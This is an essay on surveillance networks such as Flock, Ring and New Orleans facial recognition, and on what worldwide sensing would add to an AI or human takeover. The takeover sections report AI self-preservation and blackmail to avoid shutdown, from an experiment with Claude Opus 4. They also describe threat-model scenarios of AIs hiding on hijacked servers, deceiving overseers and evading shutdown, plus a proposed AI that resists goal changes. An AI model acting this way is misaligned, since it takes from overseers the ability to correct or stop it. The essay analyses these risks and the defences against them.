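Popa (2026) explains in *Flock surveillance cameras are spreading across the US* that each plate reader is a small computer running a modified version of Android. It reads the plate and sends images to a database, where AI software tags details such as the car's make, colour and bumper stickers. An officer who has no plate number can type "green sedan with an American flag bumper sticker" and get matching pictures within seconds, because the software has already analysed the images.

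Once the officer has identified a car, the system can map where it has been, predict its route and list the vehicles that often appear near it, according to Reason's *The belated backlash against Flock cameras* (2026). Listing nearby vehicles this way is called convoy analysis. Like the phone matching in Tehran, it can also pick out colleagues who only share a commute.

The cameras photograph people as well. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of searches for people by description, such as "person on skateboard" or a heavy-set man in a black and white hat. Some mentioned the person's race or signs of their politics. These searches are far less precise than a search for a plate. If a city's cameras photograph 50,000 pedestrians in a day and one in a thousand fits the description, the search returns fifty people, and at least forty-nine of them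 are not the person the officer is looking for.

Flock Safety argues in *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) that it does not track anybody, because its cameras take still images at fixed places and do not keep a running record of a person's movements. This is true of each image, but the system normally keeps images for 30 days, and a search puts all the pictures of one car in order. At an average of about two scans a day, a month of images is often enough to show where someone works and which evenings they go out. Marlow gives the example of a driver who passes the same camera every Tuesday evening on the way to an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting, and who may stop going for fear that someone will notice. Courts are still deciding when police need a warrant for long-term tracking of this kind.

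### Loitering, immigration and an abortion

Officers have to give a reason for each search, and Flock's menu of reasons includes "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations". Biddle obtained the log of searches that included the cameras of Plano, a small town in Illinois, and found more than 1,200 in this category. Police forces in Illinois, neighbouring states and Norcross made these searches, some of them for people on foot. The Intercept, which published the investigation, acknowledges that the log does not separate the three offences, so nobody can tell how many of the searches were about loitering alone.

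Biddle considers the 1,200 a tiny fraction of the national total. If Plano shares its cameras nationally, its log should include any search of the whole country, but not a search confined to Florida. Most of the forces in the log were near Plano, so there are probably many similar regional searches elsewhere. Flock did not respond to Biddle's request for comment.

A town may know little about how its own cameras are used, as immigration searches show. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* identified more than 4,000 searches that local and state police ran either for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract with Flock and got the data by asking local officers. Popa writes that the ACLU counted more than 1,400 searches for ICE in Denver.

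Illinois restricts the use of plate data for immigration enforcement. State auditors found 262 immigration searches of cameras in Mount Prospect, a suburb of Chicago, between January and April 2025. The Village of Mount Prospect said its police did not know about the searches until the auditors told them. Shaw Local (2026), an Illinois news outlet, reports that the state also found that US Customs and Border Protection had gained access to Illinois data, in breach of state law, and ordered Flock to end that access. The officers who searched from other states may not have broken any law in their own states. In a shared network, the protection of camera data from a strict state depends on the sharing settings and the honesty of the people searching.

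The same audit turned up a May 2025 search by a sheriff's officer in Johnson County, Texas, for a woman who had had an abortion. The officer searched more than 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion is legal. Flock Safety replied that she was a missing person, was never under criminal investigation in the county, and was not charged. According to Techdirt, a technology policy blog, the officer made the search on behalf of her boyfriend, who wanted her prosecuted. Documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation published in October 2025 show that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the foetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. The prosecutors told them they could not. Flock was right that she was not charged, but its claim that there was no criminal investigation is hard to reconcile with the documents.

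### Officers who searched for people they knew

*The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that by August 2026 *The Washington Post* had found more than 50 cases of officers misusing plate-reader databases, often to follow wives, girlfriends or former partners. In San Jose, California, an officer looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she had been. The force dismissed the officer, but prosecutors did not charge him, partly because California's law on unauthorised searches did not cover plate data.

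The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that wants tighter limits on the cameras, keeps a list of such cases. The list includes a South Carolina lieutenant who allegedly ran 62 searches on his spouse and other people he knew, and a Massachusetts officer who looked up a woman he had a restraining order against.

The true rate of misuse is unknown. The fifty reported cases are few compared with 12 million searches, but they are only the ones that somebody noticed, and an officer can disguise an improper search by typing "investigation" as the reason. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) reports that the sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85 of them (11%) for a closer look. Some of the 85 turned out to be legitimate, including searches in murder investigations. The true rate could be many times the reported one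 and still be a small share of all searches.

Honest use can harm people too. Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida driver, told senators that police had wrongly arrested her over a fatal crash based on a Flock image of her car. The camera was three miles from the crash, according to *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network* (Figueroa, 2026). It had apparently recorded her car correctly, but the police drew the wrong conclusion from the image.

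Since 2025, Flock has promised better controls, including software that flags unusual searches and an option for police forces to require a case number. In December 2026 it announced another product to curb misuse but didn't explain how it would work. Requiring a case number would probably help most, because a supervisor can check it against a real case, but Flock leaves that decision to the forces whose officers need checking.

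### Whether the cameras solve crimes

Police chiefs are enthusiastic about the cameras. In Joliet, Illinois, the chief told Shaw Local that they had been instrumental every time his officers solved a major crime. Flock credits its license plate readers with finding more than 1,000 missing people. Individual cases are often convincing, since a plate number and a direction of travel are what a detective needs in the hour after a kidnapping.

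It is much harder to say how many of these crimes police would have solved anyway. In 2024 Flock published a study that credited its technology with helping to solve 10% of reported crime in the United States. Johnny Nhan, a criminologist at Texas Christian University who had helped oversee the study, later said the police records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistics.

In 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University ran an independent experiment on plate readers, though not Flock's. They randomly assigned patrols with plate readers to some high-crime areas in Virginia and not to others, and found no measurable drop in crime where the patrols went. The experiment measured deterrence using a few readers mounted on cars, so it is weak evidence on whether a dense fixed network helps detectives afterwards. Flock has enough customers to arrange a fair test, which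 would introduce the cameras in randomly chosen districts first and compare the share of crimes solved.

### Security flaws

Michael got the data for his map because Flock had left an access token, a kind of digital key, on its servers where anyone could use it without logging in. According to DeFlock The USA, he reported this in November 2025, wrote twice more, and received one reply. The leaked records gave the positions of devices, including one named "FBI Pilot Camera" at the bureau's headquarters, but contained no pictures. Michael warned that foreign states could use the network to follow soldiers and politicians. They would need the images for that. The location records alone would mostly help them decide which cameras to attack.

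Other flaws did expose images. In December 2025 the engineer Benn Jordan and journalists found at least 60 Condor cameras whose live video and controls were open to anyone on the internet. Flock called this a limited misconfiguration and fixed it. Jordan and the researcher Jon Gaines had also shown that someone could take control of a plate reader by pressing a button on it in the right sequence. Flock replied that an attacker would have to reach the camera in person. At the Senate hearing in September 2026, Jordan said Flock's storage was still not secure enough but that the company seemed to be taking the problem more seriously, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). Flock's chief executive declined to testify.

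Stolen passwords may be a greater danger than break-ins to the cameras themselves. In 2025 Senator Ron Wyden reported that criminals had obtained the logins of at least 35 Flock customers, and that Flock did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Flock said that 97% of its police customers had turned this protection on. The other 3% might amount to 150 forces, and a thief with a password from one of them could search as widely as the force itself.

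### Ring's lost dogs

Amazon's Ring reached a similar scale by selling video doorbells and outdoor cameras to millions of households that wanted to see who was at the door. In late 2025 it introduced Search Party, which uses many owners' cameras to look for lost dogs. Someone who has lost a dog posts a picture in the Ring app, and Amazon's software looks for a similar animal in recent recordings from nearby outdoor cameras. If it finds one, it alerts that camera's owner, who decides whether to share the clip. Ring turned the feature on by default for eligible cameras, so most owners joined without opting in.

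On 8 February 2026 Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl, showing cameras lighting up house by house as they looked for a lost dog. Many viewers immediately thought of a search for a person. Ring answered that Search Party could not process human faces, but it had recently introduced a separate feature that recognises the faces of visitors whom the owner has named. Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, had written in an internal email, which leaked soon afterwards, that the search was "first for finding dogs" and imagined a future in which such technology would eliminate crime in neighbourhoods.

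The advertisement also drew attention to a plan from October 2025 to link Ring with Flock. The plan would have let police who used Flock ask Ring owners near a crime for video, and each owner could have agreed or refused. The companies dropped it four days after the Super Bowl. Ring said that the work would take more time and money than expected, and that no customer's video had ever gone to Flock. Techdirt attributed the decision to the public reaction, which is likely given the timing. Ring kept a similar arrangement with Axon, another police supplier.

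Owners can refuse police requests for video, but Ring itself may still be able to view it. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, alleged that Ring had once let employees and contractors watch any customer's video, and that one employee had viewed thousands of recordings of women in bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring paid $5.8 million to settle the case and said it had ended the practices years earlier. Owners can encrypt their video so that Ring cannot view it, but they lose many of the features that depend on Amazon's software, including Search Party.

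### Live facial recognition in New Orleans

In New Orleans, the network belonged to Project NOLA, a charity founded by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde. It manages thousands of cameras on homes, businesses and churches, about 200 of which could recognise faces. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that, from early 2023, the charity's software compared passers-by with a list of wanted people and sent alerts with their location to officers' phones. The alerts contributed to at least 34 arrests.

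A 2022 city ordinance allowed the police to use facial recognition only to identify particular suspects in serious crimes, and required trained examiners to check each match. The live alerts bypassed the examiners. Because a private group owned the cameras and ran the software, the police could receive results from a system the city had never authorised them to operate. The police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the automatic alerts in April 2025 while lawyers examined whether they were legal.

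A month later ten men escaped from the city's jail, and Project NOLA's cameras spotted two of them in the French Quarter. This was an ideal task for the system because there were few targets and recent photographs of them. Everyday use is harder. If 200 cameras each scanned 5,000 faces a day, then even at the very low error rate that London's police reported, officers would get about three false alerts a day, each directing them to the wrong person.

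### Leaving the network

Flock and Ring each gathered their cameras through contracts that customers can end. By late 2026, police misuse and other controversies had led some municipalities to cancel their Flock contracts, Primack (2026) reports in *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*. Lincoln Park, a suburb of Detroit, covered its cameras with black plastic bags while the council considered what to do. Investors had valued Flock at $8.4 billion in April, but in December it cut 391 jobs after growing more slowly than it had expected. Its founders told the remaining staff that the past year had been the company's hardest, and that the company heard from grateful victims of crime every day.

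A town that cancels its contract can have trouble getting the cameras removed. After Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract in 2025, Flock took down most of the cameras, then put them back up without permission. The city had to send a legal demand and cover the cameras before the company removed them again. Cancelling also does little for residents who drive into the next town, where cameras still record them. A town that removes a dozen plate readers shrinks the network by only about 0.01%, so thousands of councils would each have to cancel their own contracts to dismantle it.

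The company can change far more at once. When Illinois objected to the border agency's access, it only had to give its order to Flock. A new owner or a government with a court order would also have to deal with one company instead of 6,000 customers. Verkada, a rival whose chief executive also declined to testify, told Roll Call that it has no national network and that customers can reach only their own data. That restriction protects people from a curious officer in another state, but not from someone with an administrator's login at Verkada, as the 2021 break-in showed.

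Instead of cancelling, Mount Prospect kept its cameras, left the national search and withdrew access from police forces that had broken Illinois law. Its detectives can still use the cameras to look for a stolen car. If many towns did the same, they would keep most of the local benefit, and an officer in Georgia who wanted a search in Illinois would have to call a police force there and explain the request.

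## What worldwide sensing would add to a takeover by an AI or by people

A takeover here means that an AI or a few people gain control of a country or the world and nobody else can take it back. Nobody could do this with cameras alone, although a police officer can misuse Flock's cameras to follow a former partner. Several writers have described how a takeover might happen, and cameras play a small part in their accounts.

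### What the AI can see in the written scenarios

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote one of the best-known arguments that AIs could win, Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, in 2022. He leaves aside why AIs would attack and asks only whether they would succeed. His AIs are no cleverer than skilled people, but there are a great many of them. He supposes that training the first such model takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run it for

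10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year, about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers.

They would also need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", meaning servers or land where nobody can switch them off. They might bribe, deceive or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or hack a company's servers while making everything there look normal. From the headquarters they could develop weapons, build robots and break into other computers. Karnofsky doesn't mention cameras in this argument, but an AI that had broken into most of the world's computers would presumably control many cameras too.

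These copies would have plenty of computing power to analyse camera images, but getting access to the cameras would be harder. Together, the copies would perform about 3 × 10²² operations a second. By the earlier estimate for 1.2 billion connected cameras, analysing an image from each one every ten seconds would take about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or less than 1% of the total.

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, contains much more surveillance. At first, people use it to watch each other and the AI. The American government wiretaps employees of the leading company, OpenBrain, and catches a Chinese spy. Older AIs check all the code that the newest one, Agent-4, writes, and probes of its internal workings suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover suspiciously often. A whistleblower leaks this warning to the press.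 A committee from the company and the government then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 learns office politics from the company's emails and chat messages, and later from senior officials who consult it for hours every day. Within months it knows everything important in the company and the government. The people it needs to influence tell it what they think, so it doesn't have to hack cameras.

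Sensing matters more at the end of the AI 2027 scenario, which Vitalik Buterin quotes in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In 2030, the AI kills most people with biological weapons, and drones hunt down survivors in places such as bunkers. Finding them would require good sensors, but the AI has already won by then.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide possible routes to catastrophe into steps and ask what could block each one. They count data, money, computing and help from people among the resources that could make an AI more effective, but note that an extra resource may be irrelevant to the task. Their discussion of shutdown is mainly about how well people can observe the AI.

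### What an AI could gain from more cameras

An AI could use worldwide sensing to find opponents, notice plans to switch it off, check whether people obey it, and learn how the physical world responds to its actions. Most of these uses require far fewer sensors than the world contains.

Cameras are good at finding a known person but poor at identifying unknown opponents. Israel already knew whom it was looking for in Tehran, but someone who quietly organises resistance looks like everyone else in the street. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 100 million are organisers, and software that combines all the available data detects 99% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It would flag about a million people, only 990 of them organisers. A ruler who doesn't care about mistakes could still use this list, as the authorities in Xinjiang have acted on very crude ones. But detaining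 a million innocent people would give their relatives a reason to resist. Private messages would probably narrow the list much more than pictures would, because people write down what they intend to do.

Messages are also the best place to look for plans to switch an AI off. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave AI models access to a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive intended to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid shutdown, so the figure is little guide to how often this would happen in practice. But the experiment shows that an inbox can supply all the information a model needs to interfere with a shutdown.

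Cameras would be more useful if the people planning a shutdown stopped using computers and met in person. Even then, the AI would have to watch only those people. If 10,000 people worldwide could order or carry out the shutdown, and ten cameras covered each of them, the AI would need 100,000 cameras, or one in every 12,000 in the world.

The case for sensing is strongest when it comes to obedience. An AI without a body depends on people or machines to carry out its instructions. If it pays a man to install servers in a warehouse, he can send it a fake photograph, but a live camera is harder to fool. For a whole population, suppose that breaking a rule is worth *g* to someone, the punishment would cost them *P*, and the chance of being caught is *q*. Someone who considers only these things obeys when

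*qP* > *g*.

If the punishment is twenty times as large as the gain, a 5% chance of getting caught is enough to deter people. A harsh ruler therefore needs far fewer sensors than a mild one. This formula is only a rough guide, because people misjudge such odds and some resist whatever the punishment.

To learn how its actions affect the physical world, an AI mostly needs sensors where it is acting. Iran, for example, used hacked cameras to check where its missiles had landed. An AI developing a new material would need sensors in the laboratory, and doorbell cameras around the world would not help.

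The one advantage of worldwide coverage over a small set of cameras would be that the AI could search stored images for anyone's past movements, including those of people it had not expected to oppose it. Israel reportedly could trace anyone's past movements this way in Tehran.

### Why sensing may matter less than it seems

Worldwide sensing seems to be more a result of power than a source of it. An AI with enough money or hacking skill can get cameras, but cameras alone give it few ways to get anything else. An AI with only cameras could blackmail people with what it saw, but it couldn't pay them or unlock a door.

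Information also does not make people act. The plotters who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the head of the KGB, so they had plenty of surveillance. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not storm the parliament building in Moscow. More cameras would not have changed the officers' minds. In AI 2027, the committee could still stop Agent-4 and has good reasons to, but a majority votes not to.

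People can also blind or deceive sensors. The Michigan suburb blinded its plate readers by putting plastic bags over them. In 1944 the Allies used dummy landing craft, false radio traffic and double agents to convince Germany that the main invasion would come near Calais, and Germany kept large forces there for weeks after the landings in Normandy. Sensor fusion makes such deception harder, because the false evidence has to agree across cameras, phones and radio. The Allies succeeded because they controlled most of what the Germans could observe. An AI that relied on other people's cameras would have a similar weakness.

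But people will cover cameras only if they know they are in danger. In AI 2027, most people are enjoying new apps and a booming economy while they lose control. Covering a camera also attracts attention, because an observer who suddenly loses the view of a street knows where to look.

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that an AI could win as cleanly as it does in AI 2027. He expects better air filters, sensors that detect new viruses, software without serious flaws, and personal AIs that protect their users from manipulation. He argues that these defences don't have to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would even partly fail would discourage an AI that already had a lot to lose. Sensing could weaken this deterrent, because an AI that could see which buildings had working filters could better predict the result of an attack.

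Kokotajlo replied in the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that nobody in that ending ever learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone. This is a strong objection to relying on personal AIs, which might side with the attacker, but a weaker one to relying on air filters, which work whether or not AIs are loyal.

### How AI could replace loyal watchers

The nearer danger may be a small group of people with obedient AIs. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought make this case in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials willing to cooperate, but AI could do much of their work. A head of state could replace officials with AIs that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty before an army or a ministry installs them. A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves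 and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons.

East Germany shows how many people surveillance used to require. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and roughly 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million. AI could take over their work in stages:

1. **Collecting information.** Informers had to agree to report on colleagues and friends. Phones, cameras and microphones record people without anyone making that choice.
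2. **Reading it.** A person speaks about 16,000 words a day, according to a 2007 study by Matthias Mehl and colleagues, or some 21,000 tokens. Everything said in a country of 16 million would come to about 340 billion tokens a day. At 10 cents per million tokens, the price of a cheap model in 2025, reading it all would cost $34,000 a day. Turning the speech into text would cost extra.
3. **Choosing whom to pursue.** A Stasi officer could lose a file or quietly warn a friend. An AI would treat every file as its instructions required, unless its developers had trained it to refuse such work.
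4. **Checking the staff.** The Stasi also had to spy on its own employees. With AI there would be fewer employees to check, and software could review everything they did.
5. **Using force.** Somebody still has to break down the door. Drones and robots can do some of this, but most arrests still need police officers, and those officers can refuse.

A ruler who automated everything except the use of force would need far fewer loyal people and could afford to pay them very well. Fewer people would also know enough to leak the plan. But the system would still depend on the police and the technicians who keep the data centres running.

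Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups, test them for secret loyalties, and give several organisations access to the most capable systems. Refusal is particularly important for surveillance. A human informer can develop doubts after years of service, but millions of copies of one model are likely to react to an order in the same way, so if the developer fails to train the model to refuse, perhaps none of them will.

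A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people who seized power this way would have to trust their AI and could not easily use other people to control it. A human coup would therefore make a takeover by a disloyal AI easier. The people who led the coup might not realize for some time that they had lost control.

### Whether surveillance makes a dictatorship last

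Seizing power takes days or months, but a lasting dictatorship also has to survive its founder's death. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, the economist Bryan Caplan says he thinks better surveillance would help a totalitarian government find dissidents but probably wouldn't make it last longer. Stalin and Mao had no modern cameras and still ruled until they died. In the decades after Stalin, the Soviet government kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

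In Caplan's account, succession ended these systems. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives. Gorbachev lost control of his reforms, and the Soviet Union collapsed. Both men had risen within the party, so the greatest threat to the system came from secret doubters near the top. Senior officials were also more likely than others to see how much better people lived abroad. Under a world government, they would have no freer countries to compare with their own.

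Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country is left. He admits these are guesses, but they show that he gives much more weight to political unity than to cameras. In *What the Future Holds* (Bet On It), his summary of the chapter, he says the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession.

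Caplan wrote before a language model could read every message an official had ever sent. Such a model might find some of the secret doubters he thought a government would need brain scans or genetic tests to detect. It would be less useful against an ambitious official who says the right things for thirty years. Caplan thinks the Soviet leadership could have prevented the collapse by considering only hardliners for the top job, but it didn't make that a priority, so information wasn't the main thing it lacked.

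AI could affect succession more directly by making it unnecessary. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could preserve a government's goals for a very long time, because software does not age and its operators can compare later copies with the original. A dead leader's instructions could then remain in force after everyone who remembered him had died. Worldwide sensing would be valuable because the AI would need to detect where people were breaking his rules. The possibility of ruling without a successor challenges Caplan's argument more seriously than better cameras do.

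Totalitarian leaders also get poor information because their subordinates are afraid to bring bad news. Sensors would give the leader information without relying on subordinates, but the leader would still have to believe it. Caplan gives the example of Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

Caplan doubted that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself long enough to dominate the world. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, gives the leading company two rivals only a month behind. Such a close race makes his doubt more plausible, but a government can create a monopoly by force. In AI 2027, the White House has a plan to seize rival companies' data centres, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing from 20% to 50%.

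### Whether a scattered system can be switched off

Karnofsky concedes that the ability to unplug servers would make a takeover harder, and in AI 2027 that ability is why Agent-5 does not attempt an open coup in 2027. Running an AI on many machines removes some of this protection. If defenders had an independent 99% chance of removing each of 1,000 copies, they would have about a one in 23,000 chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of removing them all.

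However, the copies would not really be independent, because they would run similar software on similar machines and use the same internet providers. A method that removed one would probably remove many others. A surviving copy is dangerous only if it can do harm or spread again. Defenders can often make a network harmless long before they have cleaned every machine, as they have done with botnets.

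Sienicki and Sienicki similarly conclude that distribution "does not make such a network inherently uncontrollable". They recommend limiting in advance which machines can communicate, so that operators can cut off one part without losing the rest. They also recommend that the organisations involved agree who can order a shutdown and then act together, because the AI could otherwise move from a data centre that had closed to one that was still running. Finally, they call for tested shutdown procedures and independent backups to keep hospitals and power grids working during a shutdown. Without backups, an operator with the legal right to stop the system may not dare to do so.

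These measures work best when the machines' owners want the system to stop. If an AI is hiding on hijacked machines, no operator can order a shutdown, so defenders have to rely on internet providers and thousands of separate owners. If a government runs the system to stay in power, the officials who can authorise a shutdown benefit from keeping it running, so it could stay on for decades even if it is technically easy to switch off.

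Worldwide sensing would make it harder for an AI to hide. A copy that does little on a stolen server is difficult to find, but one that receives even a line of text every ten seconds from every camera on Earth takes in about 100 gigabits a second. Network operators would have to carry that traffic and might notice it, and camera owners could disconnect their cameras. An AI inside a company that already receives the recordings would be an exception, because it would produce no unusual traffic and customers would have no obvious reason to unplug their doorbell cameras.

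### What evidence would change these views

Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs finding a place where people can't shut them down. A company could test this by letting an AI try to keep a hidden program running on its servers for several months while its security staff looked for it. If the staff nearly always found the program, even when the AI was helping to run the company's security, such a place would seem much less plausible. Repeated failures to find it would count against Sienicki and Sienicki's confidence in isolation and shutdown procedures, at least as companies practise them now.

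Evidence that AIs reliably follow instructions would reduce the fear of an AI acting on its own, but that reliability would increase the danger from a small group. To reduce both risks, the AIs would also have to refuse illegal orders from their owners. Developers can test for this, although their tests might miss a secret loyalty that appears only in response to a particular phrase. The danger also depends on how many police officers and soldiers a government still needs. If drones and robots could put down a large protest without human crews, a refusal like the one that ended the Moscow coup would no longer protect people.

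Testing Caplan's view will take decades. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice with little digital surveillance. This supports his claim that cameras are not essential, but it also shows that a family can solve the succession problem without new technology. If several heavily monitored governments changed leaders and none loosened its control, surveillance would look more important than he thought.

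The value of sensing itself would be easier to measure. AI 2027 draws on tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments, companies and AIs. Researchers could run such an exercise many times, giving the AI side access to a country's cameras in half of the games and only email and documents in the other half. If the AI side won about equally often with and without the cameras, they would matter little for seizing power. The games would have to cover some years after the takeover to show whether cameras help to keep power.

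## Nick Bostrom's proposal for total surveillance as protection

Most people who build camera networks want to catch criminals, win wars or control a population. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives another reason to watch everybody. A future invention might let one person destroy a city, and the police would then have to stop everyone who planned to do so before they acted.

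### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy, and they can't put a ball back after drawing it.

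In his main example, Bostrom supposes that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes atomic bombs possible, in 1933. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but some students would have guessed the reason, and pieces of glass would have remained everywhere. In the outcome that Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and give up electricity, and the authorities raid homes and may execute anyone who has the banned materials.

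Punishment would not deter everyone. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them, and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million. Among 8.3 billion people, that would be more than 8,300.

He doubts that making people less destructive would help much, and estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a given black ball would need. Suppose the number lies between one and a thousand, a range of three factors of ten, each equally likely. Halving the residual moves it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a factor of ten, which cuts the risk by 0.3/3, or 10%. If the range goes up to a million, the cut is 5%.

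### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have widely varying motives. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom calls the hypothesis's truth an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

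Bostrom's proposal combines surveillance with effective global governance. Surveillance helps against individuals with easily obtained weapons, but not against states that gain by striking first, and he concedes that stronger control at home could even make wars between states worse. Global governance would be needed to restrain states, and it could also make every country monitor its citizens. He compares a country that refused because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

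He presents this as one reason in favour of surveillance and global governance, and says its strength depends on how probable the hypothesis is. The paper "offers no judgment" on whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. The news site Futurism left out the condition and reported that he argued mass surveillance "will be necessary". Bostrom is partly to blame for such readings. In a box for policymakers on the first page, he does not recommend such a system outright, but says that a general defence against these inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and he does not discuss the dangers until much later.

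### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's illustration is named after the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, which software interprets in real time, including the wearer's hand movements and any objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a human "freedom officer" assesses it. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

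People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Other software and staff monitor the officers. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens view an anonymised clip, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten vote to forward it. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how someone could misuse the system.

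A worn camera goes wherever its wearer goes, so it avoids the largest gap in a network of fixed cameras, the places where none are installed. It also reveals the text of encrypted messages, because it films the screen as the wearer types.

Bostrom says the world could afford total surveillance at about $140 per person per year, since the total would be less than 1% of world output, but he does not estimate the actual cost. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that price comes to $1.08 trillion, or about 1.2% of that year's output at market exchange rates. The 2019 share is below 1% only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, though by 2026 the share is narrowly below 1% without the adjustment. Bostrom thinks savings on police, courts and prisons might cover the whole expense.

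He expects the price to fall because cameras, data transmission, storage and computing are getting cheaper and automatic analysis is improving. Of these, AI has changed the analysis most. At the 2025 list price used earlier for fixed cameras, a model could read one small image from each tag every ten seconds for $79 a year. Reading one every second would cost $790, far above the threshold, though an owner of data centres would pay much less. AI has not made it cheaper to send the video. If 8.3 billion people each wore a tag sending a megabit a second, the tags would produce nearly four times as much traffic as all internet users did in 2025, so the tags would have to do much of the analysis.

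### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Eight years before Bostrom's paper, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed having an AI do the surveillance. He expected technology to let small groups do more and more damage, and saw no realistic way to stop its development. He also thought nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would stay friendly. He suggested that a more limited AI could keep order while people worked on that problem.

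The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control robots, factories, driverless cars and the automation in people's homes. Its programmed goals would include ending disease and scarcity, and preventing technologies that threatened its work. It would strongly resist changing its goals, increasing its intelligence rapidly, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is arbitrary, it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would hold back such an AI forever.

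The two proposals differ most in who can correct a mistake. In the Panopticon, software raises alerts and people decide what to do, so new laws or new officials can change how it operates. The Nanny decides for itself. People may tell it that it has misunderstood its goals, and it must consider this with an open mind, but they cannot rewrite the goals. Even after 200 years, control does not return to people. Goertzel imagines being asked what would happen if a fatal flaw came to light shortly after launch, and his whole answer is "Oops." Fixed goals would make it harder for a later dictator to take over the Nanny, but they would also preserve its designers' errors.

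According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, the AI safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe Nanny would first require solving most of the problems of friendly superhuman AI. Goertzel considered it much easier to build an AI that stays roughly as it is than one that keeps its goals while rewriting itself. But he expected designers to write the goals in explicitly, and conceded that the task might be harder if they poorly understood how their system worked. Developers of today's language models shape goals through training instead of writing them in directly, and they poorly understand how their models work, so the objection is stronger now than it was in 2011.

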